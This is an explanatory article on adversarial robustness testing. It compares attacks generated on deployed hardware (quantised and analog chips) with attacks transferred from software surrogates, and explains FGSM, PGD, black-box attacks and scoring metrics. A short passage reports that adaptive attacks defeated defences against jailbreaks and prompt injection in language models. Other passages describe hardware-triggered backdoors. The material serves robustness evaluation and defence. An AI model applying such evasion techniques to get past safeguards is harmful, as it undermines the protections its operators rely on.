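# Adversarial attacks generated on the deployed device and attacks transferred from a digital model

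## What does it mean to attack a network on one platform and test it on another?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers have studied such inputs mostly in image classification, where a change too faint for a person to notice can change the class a model assigns to a photograph. To measure how well a network resists attack, engineers generate adversarial versions of test images, feed them to the network and count its mistakes.

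An attacker can generate altered images on one machine and count the network's mistakes on another. A network trained on a graphics processor in 32-bit arithmetic may later run with 8-bit integers on a microcontroller, or as electrical conductances in an analog chip. The weights, the numbers the network learned in training, are nominally the same on all three, but each machine computes a slightly different function from them. The attacker can compute the altered image on the graphics processor and then test it on the chip, or use the chip itself to compute the image. These two tests can give different robustness scores for the same chip, so a score means little unless we know which machine was used to build the attack.

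A *platform* is the hardware and numerical format a network runs on, or a software model of that hardware. The attacker generates adversarial inputs on the *source platform*, and the tester evaluates them on the *target platform*.

### How an attacker finds an adversarial input

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. When the researchers added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static, GoogLeNet labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence. The pattern changed each input value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

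Tiny changes to an input can have a large effect because the input contains so many values. Suppose one unit in a network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can shift every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum. The sum then rises by ε times m times n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε at 0.01 and m at 0.1, the sum rises by about 3. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise of the same size has almost no such effect, because its contributions cancel on average.

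Finding the right pushes is an optimisation problem. Let x be the clean image, with values between 0 and 1, let y be its correct label, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from y. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i, and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1.

ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make. The second constraint keeps the result a valid image. Some attacks use another loss. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), for example, minimises the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and succeeds once that difference falls below zero.

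The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues solves the problem approximately in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the effect of a small change in each value, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

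xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) ).

The symbol Π stands for a projection, which returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. For example, if a value starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value starts moving in the opposite direction, which FGSM cannot do.

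PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker restarts it several times. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. But their experiments used networks whose gradients the attacker could compute, and much of the hardware that runs deployed networks doesn't compute gradients.

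Other attacks don't use gradients. The *Square* attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues repeatedly picks a square of pixels at a random position and shifts the colours inside it as far as the attack's limit on pixel changes allows. It keeps each change only if the loss improves, so it needs only the network's class scores.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) introduced *OnePixel*, which uses differential evolution to search for the position and colour of a single pixel. Differential evolution generates new candidates from a population of old ones, and each child replaces its parent if it does better. The attack needs only class probabilities, and it limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes.

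Testers run gradient-free attacks such as Square alongside PGD to check for *gradient masking*, where a model has adversarial inputs but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. If a network resists PGD but not Square, it was probably never robust.

### Two kinds of hardware

Integer quantisation stores each number in a network as a small whole number. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the scheme adopted by TensorFlow Lite, a widely used program for running networks on phones and small devices. An integer q stands for the real value r = S(q − Z), where the scale S is the gap between neighbouring values and the zero-point Z is the integer that stands for exactly 0. With 8 bits, q runs from 0 to 255. If S = 0.02 and Z = 128, a weight of 0.731 becomes the integer 165, which stands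 for 0.74, a rounding error of 0.009. A weight of 3.1 would need the integer 283, so the scheme clips it to 255, which stands for 2.54. A larger scale would clip less but round more coarsely, as Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) explain in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*. The 8-bit network takes up a quarter of the memory that it needs at 32 bits. The device multiplies the 8-bit integers, adds the products in a 32-bit register and scales the sum back to 8 bits for the next layer. Developers often simulate this first on an ordinary processor by inserting rounding steps into floating-point arithmetic. Nagel and colleagues describe such a simulation as an approximation of the device, so the simulated network and the network on the microcontroller count as two platforms.

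An analog crossbar performs the multiplication with electric currents. It is a grid of wires with a memory device at every crossing, and each device is a resistor whose conductance, the ease with which it passes current, stores one weight or part of one. The chip turns each input number into a voltage Vᵢ on row i. By Ohm's law a current of Vᵢ · Gᵢⱼ then flows through the device with conductance Gᵢⱼ where row i meets column j. By Kirchhoff's current law the currents that enter a column wire add up, so column j delivers

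Iⱼ = Σᵢ Vᵢ · Gᵢⱼ,

which is one entry of the product of the input vector and the weight matrix. With 0.1 and 0.2 volts on two rows, and conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens in one column, the column carries 1 + 6 = 7 microamperes. Every column produces its sum at the same moment, and the weights never leave the memory. The IBM chip that Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, attacked has 64 cores and room for about 4.2 million weights, in crossbars of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell holds four devices, two for the positive part of a weight and two for the negative part, since a conductance cannot fall below zero. The devices consist of phase-change memory, a material that switches between a crystalline and an amorphous state and can also settle in between. No real crossbar returns exactly the sum in the formula, and the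 term *non-ideality* covers any way in which the circuit's output departs from it.

### What the attacker knows

Security researchers sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a *white-box* attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. These may be a score for every class, which Square and OnePixel require, or only the predicted class. FGSM and PGD need white-box access to some model, but it does not have to be the target. An attacker without this access to the target can run them on a *surrogate*, a substitute model used to generate the inputs, and hope that the inputs also fool the target.

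These definitions treat the model as a mathematical object. For a network inside a device, *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) applies the distinction twice. An attacker may have full or no knowledge of the abstract model, meaning the network's architecture, and separately may have full or no knowledge of its implementation in the target device. An attacker could realistically know the first without the second, because many products use well-known published architectures. Such an attacker can obtain a full-precision version, generate adversarial images on it and try them on a phone whose manufacturer has quantised the network in some undisclosed way. A more resourceful attacker might guess from the device's memory and precision limits how the manufacturer quantised the network, and build a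 quantised surrogate.

Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, include the reverse case, in which an attacker does not know the weights but can query the network on the analog hardware and read its output scores.

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are ambiguous unless a paper also names the platform on which the attack was generated and the one on which it was tested. Two studies of crossbars, for example, label similar attacks differently. Roy and colleagues give an attacker the exact weights of a network, let the attacker compute gradients as if the hardware were accurate and digital, and then evaluate the images on a simulated crossbar. They call this a white-box attack because the attacker knows the weights. In *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*,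 Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) generate images with the loss of a software network and evaluate them on a simulated crossbar that holds the same network. They call this a black-box attack because the attacker does not know the hardware. The "white-box" results in the two papers therefore come from different experiments.

### Source platforms against target platforms

All the possible tests fit into a grid, with one row for each source platform and one column for each target.

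| Inputs generated on ↓ / evaluated on → | Full-precision software | Quantised device | Simulated analog chip | Physical analog chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision software | same-platform | transfer | transfer | transfer |
| Quantised device | transfer | same-platform | transfer | transfer |
| Simulated analog chip | transfer | transfer | same-platform | transfer |
| Physical analog chip | transfer | transfer | transfer | same-platform |

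A *same-platform attack* has the same source and target, so it lies on the diagonal. Every other cell holds a *transfer attack*. The diagonal is normally the strongest case because the attacker optimises against the same function that the tester evaluates. When the target is a physical device, a same-platform attack has to send each candidate image through that device at every step, and engineers call this a *hardware-in-the-loop attack*. Roy and colleagues also use the name for attacks in which a simulated crossbar replaces the device, so an attack described this way may not have involved a physical chip.

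Published experiments cover only some combinations of where an attack is generated and where it is tested. Bhattacharjee and Panda report three: attacks generated and tested in software, attacks generated in software and tested on a simulated crossbar (SH), and attacks generated and tested on the simulated crossbar (HH). Lammie and colleagues compare five targets: the original floating-point network, a floating-point version retrained with artificial noise, a digital accelerator with 4-bit weights, a software model of the analog chip, and the chip itself. They generated the inputs for each of the first four on the target itself but took the chip's inputs from its software model, so the chip result is a transfer attack. They ran the hardware-in-the-loop attack as a separate experiment on 1,000 test images.

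The source and target networks can also differ in more than the platform. Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate network for each number format, so their 32-bit and 2-bit networks differ in weights as well as arithmetic. When an attack generated on one fails on the other, the number format may not be the only cause. An engineer who copies the same weights to two devices can better isolate the effect of the hardware.

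Earlier work on ordinary software networks showed how much the source of an attack can matter. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM on two networks that read handwritten digits, one trained normally and the other trained on adversarial images. The standard network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs built on it, but only 40.9% of those built on the other network. The adversarially trained network did slightly worse on transferred inputs, with an error rate of 19.6%, than on its own, with 17.9%. FGSM takes a single step and can miss the worst perturbation even on the model that supplied the gradient, so a transferred input occasionally does more damage. Mądry and colleagues tested with stronger attacks and saw the usual pattern, in which direct attacks do more damage than transferred ones. Their robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept an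 accuracy of 46% against the strongest direct attack and 64% against transferred attacks.

Each of these comparisons stays within one column of the grid, where the target is fixed and only the source changes, so it shows how much a transfer attack understates the danger to that device. Comparing cells along the diagonal shows differences between the platforms, because each platform faces an attack made for it. If a paper compares a diagonal cell for one platform with an off-diagonal cell for another, part of any apparent gain in robustness may come from the weaker attack.

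### Three ways to score an attack

Papers on hardware robustness use three measures. To see how they differ, suppose a device classifies ten clean images and then attacked versions of the same images.

| Image | Correct label | Prediction, clean | Prediction, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat |
| 3 | dog | dog | cat |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog |
| 5 | bird | bird | dog |
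| 6 | bird | bird | bird |
| 7 | ship | ship | bird |
| 8 | ship | ship | cat |
| 9 | frog | cat | frog |
| 10 | frog | dog | cat |

The clean accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. *Adversarial accuracy* is the share of attacked inputs that the target still classifies correctly. Here those are images 2, 4, 6 and 9, which makes 40%. *Adversarial loss*, as Bhattacharjee and Panda define it, is clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy: 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points. (The same phrase has an unrelated meaning in Mądry and colleagues, who use it for the value of L that the attacker has maximised.)

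*Attack success rate* is the percentage of inputs that the target misclassifies under attack, counting only those it classifies correctly when clean. If eight images qualify and the attack causes errors on five of them, the rate is 62.5%. Lammie and colleagues, who call the measure adversarial success rate, take the clean predictions from the target itself, so they exclude any image that the target misclassifies without an attack, even if the source platform classified it correctly.

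Image 9 shows why simple subtraction can't convert one measure into another. The device misclassified the clean image but, by luck, classified the attacked version correctly. That raises the adversarial accuracy and lowers the adversarial loss, but doesn't change the attack success rate. Without such cases, the success rate would equal the adversarial loss divided by the clean accuracy.

Now suppose that a second, noisier device classifies only six of the ten clean images correctly, and that the attack flips three of those and corrects none of the four misclassified images. Its adversarial accuracy is 30%, its adversarial loss is 30 points and its attack success rate is 50%. The first device is more robust by adversarial accuracy, with 40% against 30%, but the second is more robust by the other two measures. An owner who expects attacks would still choose the first, because it classifies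 more images correctly both with and without an attack.

Errors in analog hardware lower clean accuracy, which can shrink the adversarial loss (clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy) without making the network more robust. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, Roy and colleagues saw clean accuracy drop from 71.42% on accurate digital hardware to 55.48% on their least ideal simulated crossbar. Since adversarial accuracy cannot fall below zero, the adversarial loss on that crossbar cannot exceed 55.48 points, while on the digital hardware it can reach 71.42. A smaller adversarial loss, which Bhattacharjee and Panda take as the sign of a more resilient network, is reliable evidence of resilience only if adversarial accuracy has also risen.

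Attack success rate is less affected by this problem because it divides by the number of clean images that the device classified correctly. Lammie and colleagues tested this by attacking a floating-point network at different stages of its training. They found the rate sufficiently independent of clean accuracy unless that accuracy was below 25%, and all five of their platforms scored between 84% and 89%. A noisy chip can classify the same clean image correctly on one pass and incorrectly on the next. Lammie and colleagues therefore alternated clean and attacked images during each run, which also limited the effect of slow changes in the chip, and repeated every evaluation on noisy platforms ten times.

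## Why is an attack generated on the target device the strongest case?

Lammie and colleagues call a same-platform attack the "strongest attack scenario". The claim holds for any hardware, because it depends only on which inputs an attacker can choose.

### The transferred input was always available

Fix an image, a target and a perturbation budget ε. The set of permitted inputs is then the same whichever machine the attacker works on. An attacker with a surrogate searches the set for the input that does the most damage to the surrogate. An attacker with the target searches the same set for the input that does the most damage to the target. Anything found on the surrogate is also open to the attacker with the target, who therefore can't end up with a worse input. If L is the target's loss and δ′ is a perturbation that someone found on a surrogate, then

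max L(x + δ, y) ≥ L(x + δ′, y),

where the maximum runs over all permitted δ.

The same holds if we count mistakes instead of measuring loss. If a transferred input makes the target misclassify an image, a perfect search of the permitted inputs on the target would also find one that does. The best same-platform attack therefore succeeds on every image where any transfer attack succeeds, and possibly on others.

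Real searches are imperfect, so an attack generated on the device can miss inputs that a transfer attack finds. An attacker who holds the device can compensate by also running every transfer attack, trying all the results on the device and keeping whichever works. Suppose that, out of five images, PGD on the device causes mistakes on images 1, 2 and 3, and inputs from the full-precision model cause mistakes on images 3 and 4. An attacker who uses both succeeds on four images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to such tests, recommends counting this way, using the best attack for each image. An attacker without the device could generate the same transferred candidates but could not find out which of them work.

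Every measured score is therefore a bound. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's true adversarial risk as its average loss when the worst permitted input replaces each clean one. The risk measured with any actual attack is at or below this value, and they call the shortfall the model's *obscurity* to the attack. Measured adversarial accuracy is likewise at or above the true accuracy. When two tests of the same device disagree, and both respect the budget, the lower accuracy is closer to the truth.

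The shortfall can be very large. Uesato and colleagues examined a defence in which one neural network cleans each image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The defence had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers knew nothing about it. When they generated inputs on the classifier alone and transferred them to the defended system, the system was still 75% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they ran PGD on the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. Deployed hardware can have the same effect as the cleaning network, because a software surrogate leaves it out of the computation.

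### How much a transferred step loses

For small perturbations we can calculate the difference. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and h the gradient of the surrogate's loss. A small change δ raises the target's loss by approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Each term is largest when δᵢ takes the full budget in the direction of gᵢ, and it then contributes ε|gᵢ|. A same-platform step therefore gains

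ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|),

which is ε times the L1 norm of g, the sum of its absolute values. An attacker with a surrogate follows the signs of h instead and gains

ε (g₁ sign(h₁) + g₂ sign(h₂) + … + gₙ sign(hₙ)),

which is ε times the dot product of g with the signs of h. Where the two gradients agree in sign, the two steps gain equally. Where they disagree, the transferred step lowers the target's loss by ε|gᵢ| instead of raising it by that amount, so each disagreement costs the attacker 2ε|gᵢ|. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this bound for several ways of measuring the budget. The two gains are equal when the surrogate is the target itself.

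In this example, the input has three values, the target gradient is (3, −1, 2), the surrogate gradient is (2, 1, 2) and the budget is 0.1.

| Input value | Target gradient | Surrogate gradient | Same-platform step | Gain on target | Transferred step | Gain on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +0.1 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | +0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
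| Total | | | | 0.6 | | 0.4 |

Suppose the target misclassifies this input once its loss has risen by 0.5. The same-platform attack then succeeds, while the transferred one fails. A tester who ran only the transfer attack would record the input as robust, although a permitted perturbation causes a misclassification. The transferred step would need a budget of 0.125 to raise the loss by 0.5, compared with about 0.083 for the same-platform step.

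An image's margin is the largest rise in loss it can withstand. The transfer test overstates robustness by the share of test images whose margins lie between the two attacks' gains in loss. If every margin is below 0.4, both attacks always succeed and the two tests agree. Agreement at a large budget therefore doesn't show that the surrogate is a good stand-in for the device at a smaller one.

Only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter here, so a surrogate with gradient (200, −0.01, 5) would serve the attacker as well as the target's own gradient. If the budget limited the perturbation's straight-line length instead of the change to each value, the ratio of the two gains would be the cosine of the angle between the gradients, about 0.80 in this example. Demontis and colleagues call this cosine *gradient alignment*. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces,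 attacks transferred better from surrogates that were better aligned with the target.

An analog surrogate may match an analog target less closely than a digital one does. Roy and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network running on a simulated analog crossbar. Adversarial inputs generated on accurate digital hardware reduced the network's accuracy to 17.56%, while inputs generated on a different simulated crossbar left it at 43.45%. An attacker who knew the target was analog but used the wrong analog model therefore did worse than one who ignored the hardware. This is probably because the target was the most nearly ideal of the study's three crossbars and the surrogate crossbar was the least ideal, so digital arithmetic was closer to the target's behavior.

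The formula describes a single small step, but PGD takes many. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) shows that the surrogate's and target's gradients can grow further apart after the first few steps, so a longer attack may transfer less of its gain than the formula predicts. The formula is even less accurate on a quantised device, because rounding makes the loss a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. The inclusion argument doesn't use gradients, so it still holds there.

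### The ordering compares the best attacks, not every algorithm

PGD and similar methods only approximate the best permitted input, so a poor search on the target can find a weaker attack than a good search elsewhere. The result can also depend on the software used. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 102 attacks and scores each one by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, a variant of PGD called APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, ART. Lammie and colleagues generated their attacks with ART. The APGD result doesn't cover the plain PGD they used, but it is a reason to check an attack's implementation before trusting a high robustness score.

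The number of queries or steps an attack is given matters as much. Roy and colleagues ran the Square attack on a digital CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 4/255, and accuracy fell to 9.29%. Because their simulated crossbars were slow, they allowed only 30 queries in the hardware-in-the-loop version. With 30 queries, even the digital network kept 67.5% accuracy, although the perturbation budget was twice as large. A tester who gives a slow device fewer steps than its software surrogate may therefore find the transfer attack stronger only because the on-device attack had fewer steps.

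Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that an attack using only output scores can sometimes work better than a gradient attack, even when the attacker knows everything about the model. When a transferred input works better than an attack generated on the target, researchers usually suspect that the search on the target failed.

On a device with random noise, one attack is stronger than another if it is more likely to succeed. Suppose the best input generated on a chip fools it on 70% of passes and a transferred input fools it on 50%. If we try each once, there is a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that the transferred input works and the other doesn't. Only repeated passes show which is better. Similarly, an attacker who keeps the first candidate that works may be misled, since it may have worked by luck. A careful tester picks the candidate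 on one set of passes and scores it on another.

An attack on a noisy device should therefore maximise the average loss over the noise. The standard method, *expectation over transformation*, averages the gradient over several random draws at each step. Uesato and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. The defence kept 36% accuracy on ImageNet when the attack used a fixed set of 21 resized and padded versions. Accuracy fell to 1% when the attack drew new random versions throughout and so optimised the average loss.

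### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the hardware

Security engineers have long had a reason to prefer the stronger test. Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work on cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about how it works except a small secret, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and tell testers to assume that the attacker knows the defence completely. They call the opposite approach "security through obscurity".

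A paper that credits an analog chip or a quantised processor with extra robustness is treating it as a defence, even if it was not designed as one. Generating adversarial inputs on a full-precision model and transferring them to the device simulates an attacker who is unaware of the device. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) dismisses security against such attackers as "not useful", and points out that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is present.

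Roy and colleagues give a reason why hardware might be an exception. The errors in a crossbar arise deep inside the circuit, where outsiders can hardly measure them, and a manufacturer may not disclose the technology. Carlini and colleagues offer a way to judge this, accepting a secret if its owner can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness on every pass qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

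Analog chips have both kinds of error. Read noise changes from one pass to the next, so an attacker who knows its distribution still can't predict the next draw. Programming error arises once, when the engineer writes the weights into memory, and its pattern differs from chip to chip. An attacker with enough access can estimate that pattern, as Lammie and colleagues did by feeding 2,000 test vectors through each crossbar. Changing the pattern requires reprogramming the chip. By the standard of Carlini and colleagues, a tester may keep the next draw of read noise from the attacker but should not assume that programming error will stay secret.

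Earlier defences did badly when tested this way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. By 2020 most researchers were trying *adaptive attacks*, designed for the specific defence being tested, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences they chose. Many of the original tests had reused attacks designed for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole system from input to output, which for a deployed network includes the device's arithmetic.

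Tests with fixed or weak attacks have also overestimated defences for language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences meant to stop people from extracting forbidden answers or slipping hidden instructions into the text that a model reads. Such tests had originally found success rates near zero for most of the twelve. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. These attacks change words rather than pixels, so the percentages don't apply to chips. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's language model, treats non-adaptive tests as a useful baseline that misses what a resourceful attacker would do. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites Kerckhoffs's principle and adds that attackers may obtain a system's details by inference or by breaking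 into a network.

An adaptive attack can be generated on a platform other than the target device. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but has no access to its weights or gradients. Similarly, an attacker who knows the design of an analog chip might build a good software model of it and use that model to generate inputs. This adaptive attack is still a transfer attack, and it does not account for features unique to the individual chip.

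Kerckhoffs's principle also affects how much evidence a surprising result needs. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness to small perturbations as still largely unsolved after a decade of work, and many evaluations as lacking rigour. If a network that fails easily in software appears robust on a chip, a weak attack is therefore a more likely explanation than a solution to the problem, at least until someone has generated the attack on the chip.

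### Comparing two platforms

Suppose two devices, A and B, are equally vulnerable. Each keeps 30% accuracy against the best attack made for it and 50% against adversarial inputs made for the other device.

| Inputs generated on | Accuracy of device A | Accuracy of device B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 30% |

A tester who generates one set of inputs on A and uses it on both devices will conclude that B is 20 points more robust, and one who generates the set on B will conclude the same about A. Only the two same-platform results, 30% and 30%, correctly show that the devices are equally robust. Sharing one set of inputs biases the comparison, even though both devices face identical images, because the attacker has optimised those images against only one device.

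This problem affects many hardware studies, because the shared inputs usually come from the full-precision model and the new hardware is always device B. In the main comparison by Lammie and colleagues, only the physical chip was attacked with transferred inputs, because same-platform attacks are difficult to carry out on noisy hardware. Its score is therefore not fully comparable with the other four.

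Generating each attack on the device it targets does not guarantee that the attacks are equally strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that the best attack on one model may perform much worse on another. If PGD works well on device A but fails on B because B's gradients are hard to estimate, B will look robust even though the attack was generated on B itself. They also reject conclusions such as "A is more robust against one attack and B against another". It is better to run several attacks on each device, including gradient-free and transferred ones, and to count an image as robust only if all of them fail. The images, budget and search effort should be the same for both devices.

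### What "strongest" does not mean

The strongest attack may not be the most likely one. Demontis and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot query the target as the most realistic case, and many attackers will never hold the device. The worst case still matters, even to engineers who expect no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search might find it.

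An attack generated on the target device is rarely the easiest to produce. Lammie and colleagues had to record the inputs to every layer of their chip and estimate its actual weights before they could compute a gradient. Each step of the attack depended on the result of the one before, so the chip could not process many inputs in an overlapping sequence. The attack was slow enough for the conductances to drift while it ran. An attacker with a software surrogate needs only an ordinary graphics processor.

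An attack generated on the target device does not necessarily scale to many devices. Lammie and colleagues note that inputs generated on one analog chip are specific to that chip, and so are of little use against many chips at once. For example, an input might fool the chip it was generated on 90% of the time and other chips of the same model 40% of the time, while an input generated in software fools every chip 60% of the time. The first input is stronger against its own chip, but across a thousand chips it would succeed on about 400, and the software input on about 600.

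## Why does the same network behave differently on different hardware?

The differences between platforms range from tiny rounding errors on ordinary processors to much larger errors in analog circuits. An attacker can work out some of these differences in advance by copying the target's arithmetic or measuring its errors, but nobody can predict others, such as the noise in an analog chip's next pass.

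### How a hardware difference stops an attack

A hardware difference can defeat a transferred attack by making the surrogate's gradient point in the wrong direction, so the attacker uses up the allowed perturbation on changes that have little effect on the target. The hardware difference can also change the target's decision at inference, when the trained network classifies an input. An attacker with access to the device can avoid the gradient problem by following the target's own loss, but access does not undo a changed decision.

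In the previous section's example with three input values, the loss had to rise by 0.5, so the transferred step (0.4) failed and the same-platform step (0.6) succeeded. Suppose the hardware also changes how the target classifies this image, and the loss must now rise by 0.7. Both steps fail, and access to the device no longer helps. For another image, the same hardware may lower the threshold to 0.3, and both steps succeed. Such changes in classification therefore make a network more robust only if they raise thresholds more often than they lower them.

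### Floating-point arithmetic

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

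Neural networks consist largely of long sums, and different processors add the terms in different orders. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) squared and added up 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01, on two Nvidia graphics processors. The exact answer is 1, but the A100 returned 0.99999994 and the H100 returned 0.99999905.

The software also affects the order of the steps. Programs such as PyTorch pass their matrix products to a linear-algebra library, or *backend*, which splits each matrix into blocks that suit the processor's memory. The standard for these libraries defines the inputs and outputs but not the order of the steps. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), the order can also change with the *batch size* (the number of inputs processed together), the memory size and the machine-learning framework.

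Such small differences rarely change the predicted class unless the two highest class scores are almost equal, which means the input is very close to the network's decision boundary. But an attacker can move an input there on purpose. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) studied six libraries, including those of Intel, Nvidia and Apple, and searched for images that the same network classifies differently depending on the library. They ran the network on several libraries at once and gave each library a different target class. The gradients then pulled the image towards several classes, which kept it close to the boundary. At each step they rounded the image to valid 8-bit values, and they stopped when the libraries disagreed. One network assigned some of these images three different classes, depending on the library.

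In the 2026 work on graphics processors, the attacker alters the network instead of the image. An attacker who supplies the network can move its decision boundary next to a chosen image, then adjust the weights until two processors classify that image differently. This worked in more than 90% of attempts on most pairs of processors, and the network kept nearly all its accuracy on other images.

Without an attacker, disagreements are much rarer. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), changing the backend altered text classifiers' scores but none of their labels. Changing the batch shape flipped two labels in a 16-bit format. Both flips disappeared with matrix-multiplication code whose results do not depend on the batch.

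An attacker who knows the processor, the library and the batch size can usually reproduce these differences exactly by running the same set-up. The exception is code that adds numbers in the order the processor's parallel threads finish, because that order can vary between identical runs. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, ran a simple linear classifier 1,000 times on the same inputs and saw the predicted class change for inputs very close to the decision boundary. In 64-bit arithmetic, no order of addition could change the class of inputs more than about 2.4 billionths from the boundary. The affected zone is wider at lower precision.

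An attacker who can't predict the order of addition may still be able to influence it. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications of a carefully chosen size on the same processor, which pushed inputs near the decision boundary into the class they wanted at least 82.7% of the time. They estimate that standard tests, which ignore the order of addition, can overstate robustness by up to 4.6%. Floating-point differences could therefore explain a gap of a few percentage points between two processors, but probably not a gap of tens of points.

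### Quantisation

Rounding to a few bits is coarse enough to erase a perturbation completely. Bernhard and colleagues call this *quantisation value shift*. Their networks with 2, 3 or 4 bits use the rounding rule

Q(x) = round((2ⁿ − 1) · x) / (2ⁿ − 1),

where x lies between 0 and 1 and n is the number of bits. With 2 bits the only possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The table applies the rule to an activation, a number that one layer of the network passes to the next.

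| | Full precision | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| Attacked image | 0.48 | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| Slightly stronger attack | 0.51 | 0.533 | 0.667 |

On the full-precision network, the attack raises the activation by 0.08, from 0.40 to 0.48. On the 2-bit network, both values fall into the same bucket, so the value passed to the next layer does not change. The slightly stronger attack crosses into the next bucket, and rounding turns a change of 0.11 into one of 0.333. Quantisation can therefore weaken or strengthen a perturbation, depending on where the activation lies within its bucket. Rounding the weights has a similar effect. At 2 bits, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0, so changing the input it multiplies has no effect through that weight.

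Rounding gives the same result every time, so an attacker who knows the number format and the scale of each layer can predict it exactly. An attacker who works on the quantised network would see that 0.48 has no effect and could increase it to 0.51. Value shift mainly protects against attackers who don't know how the device rounds.

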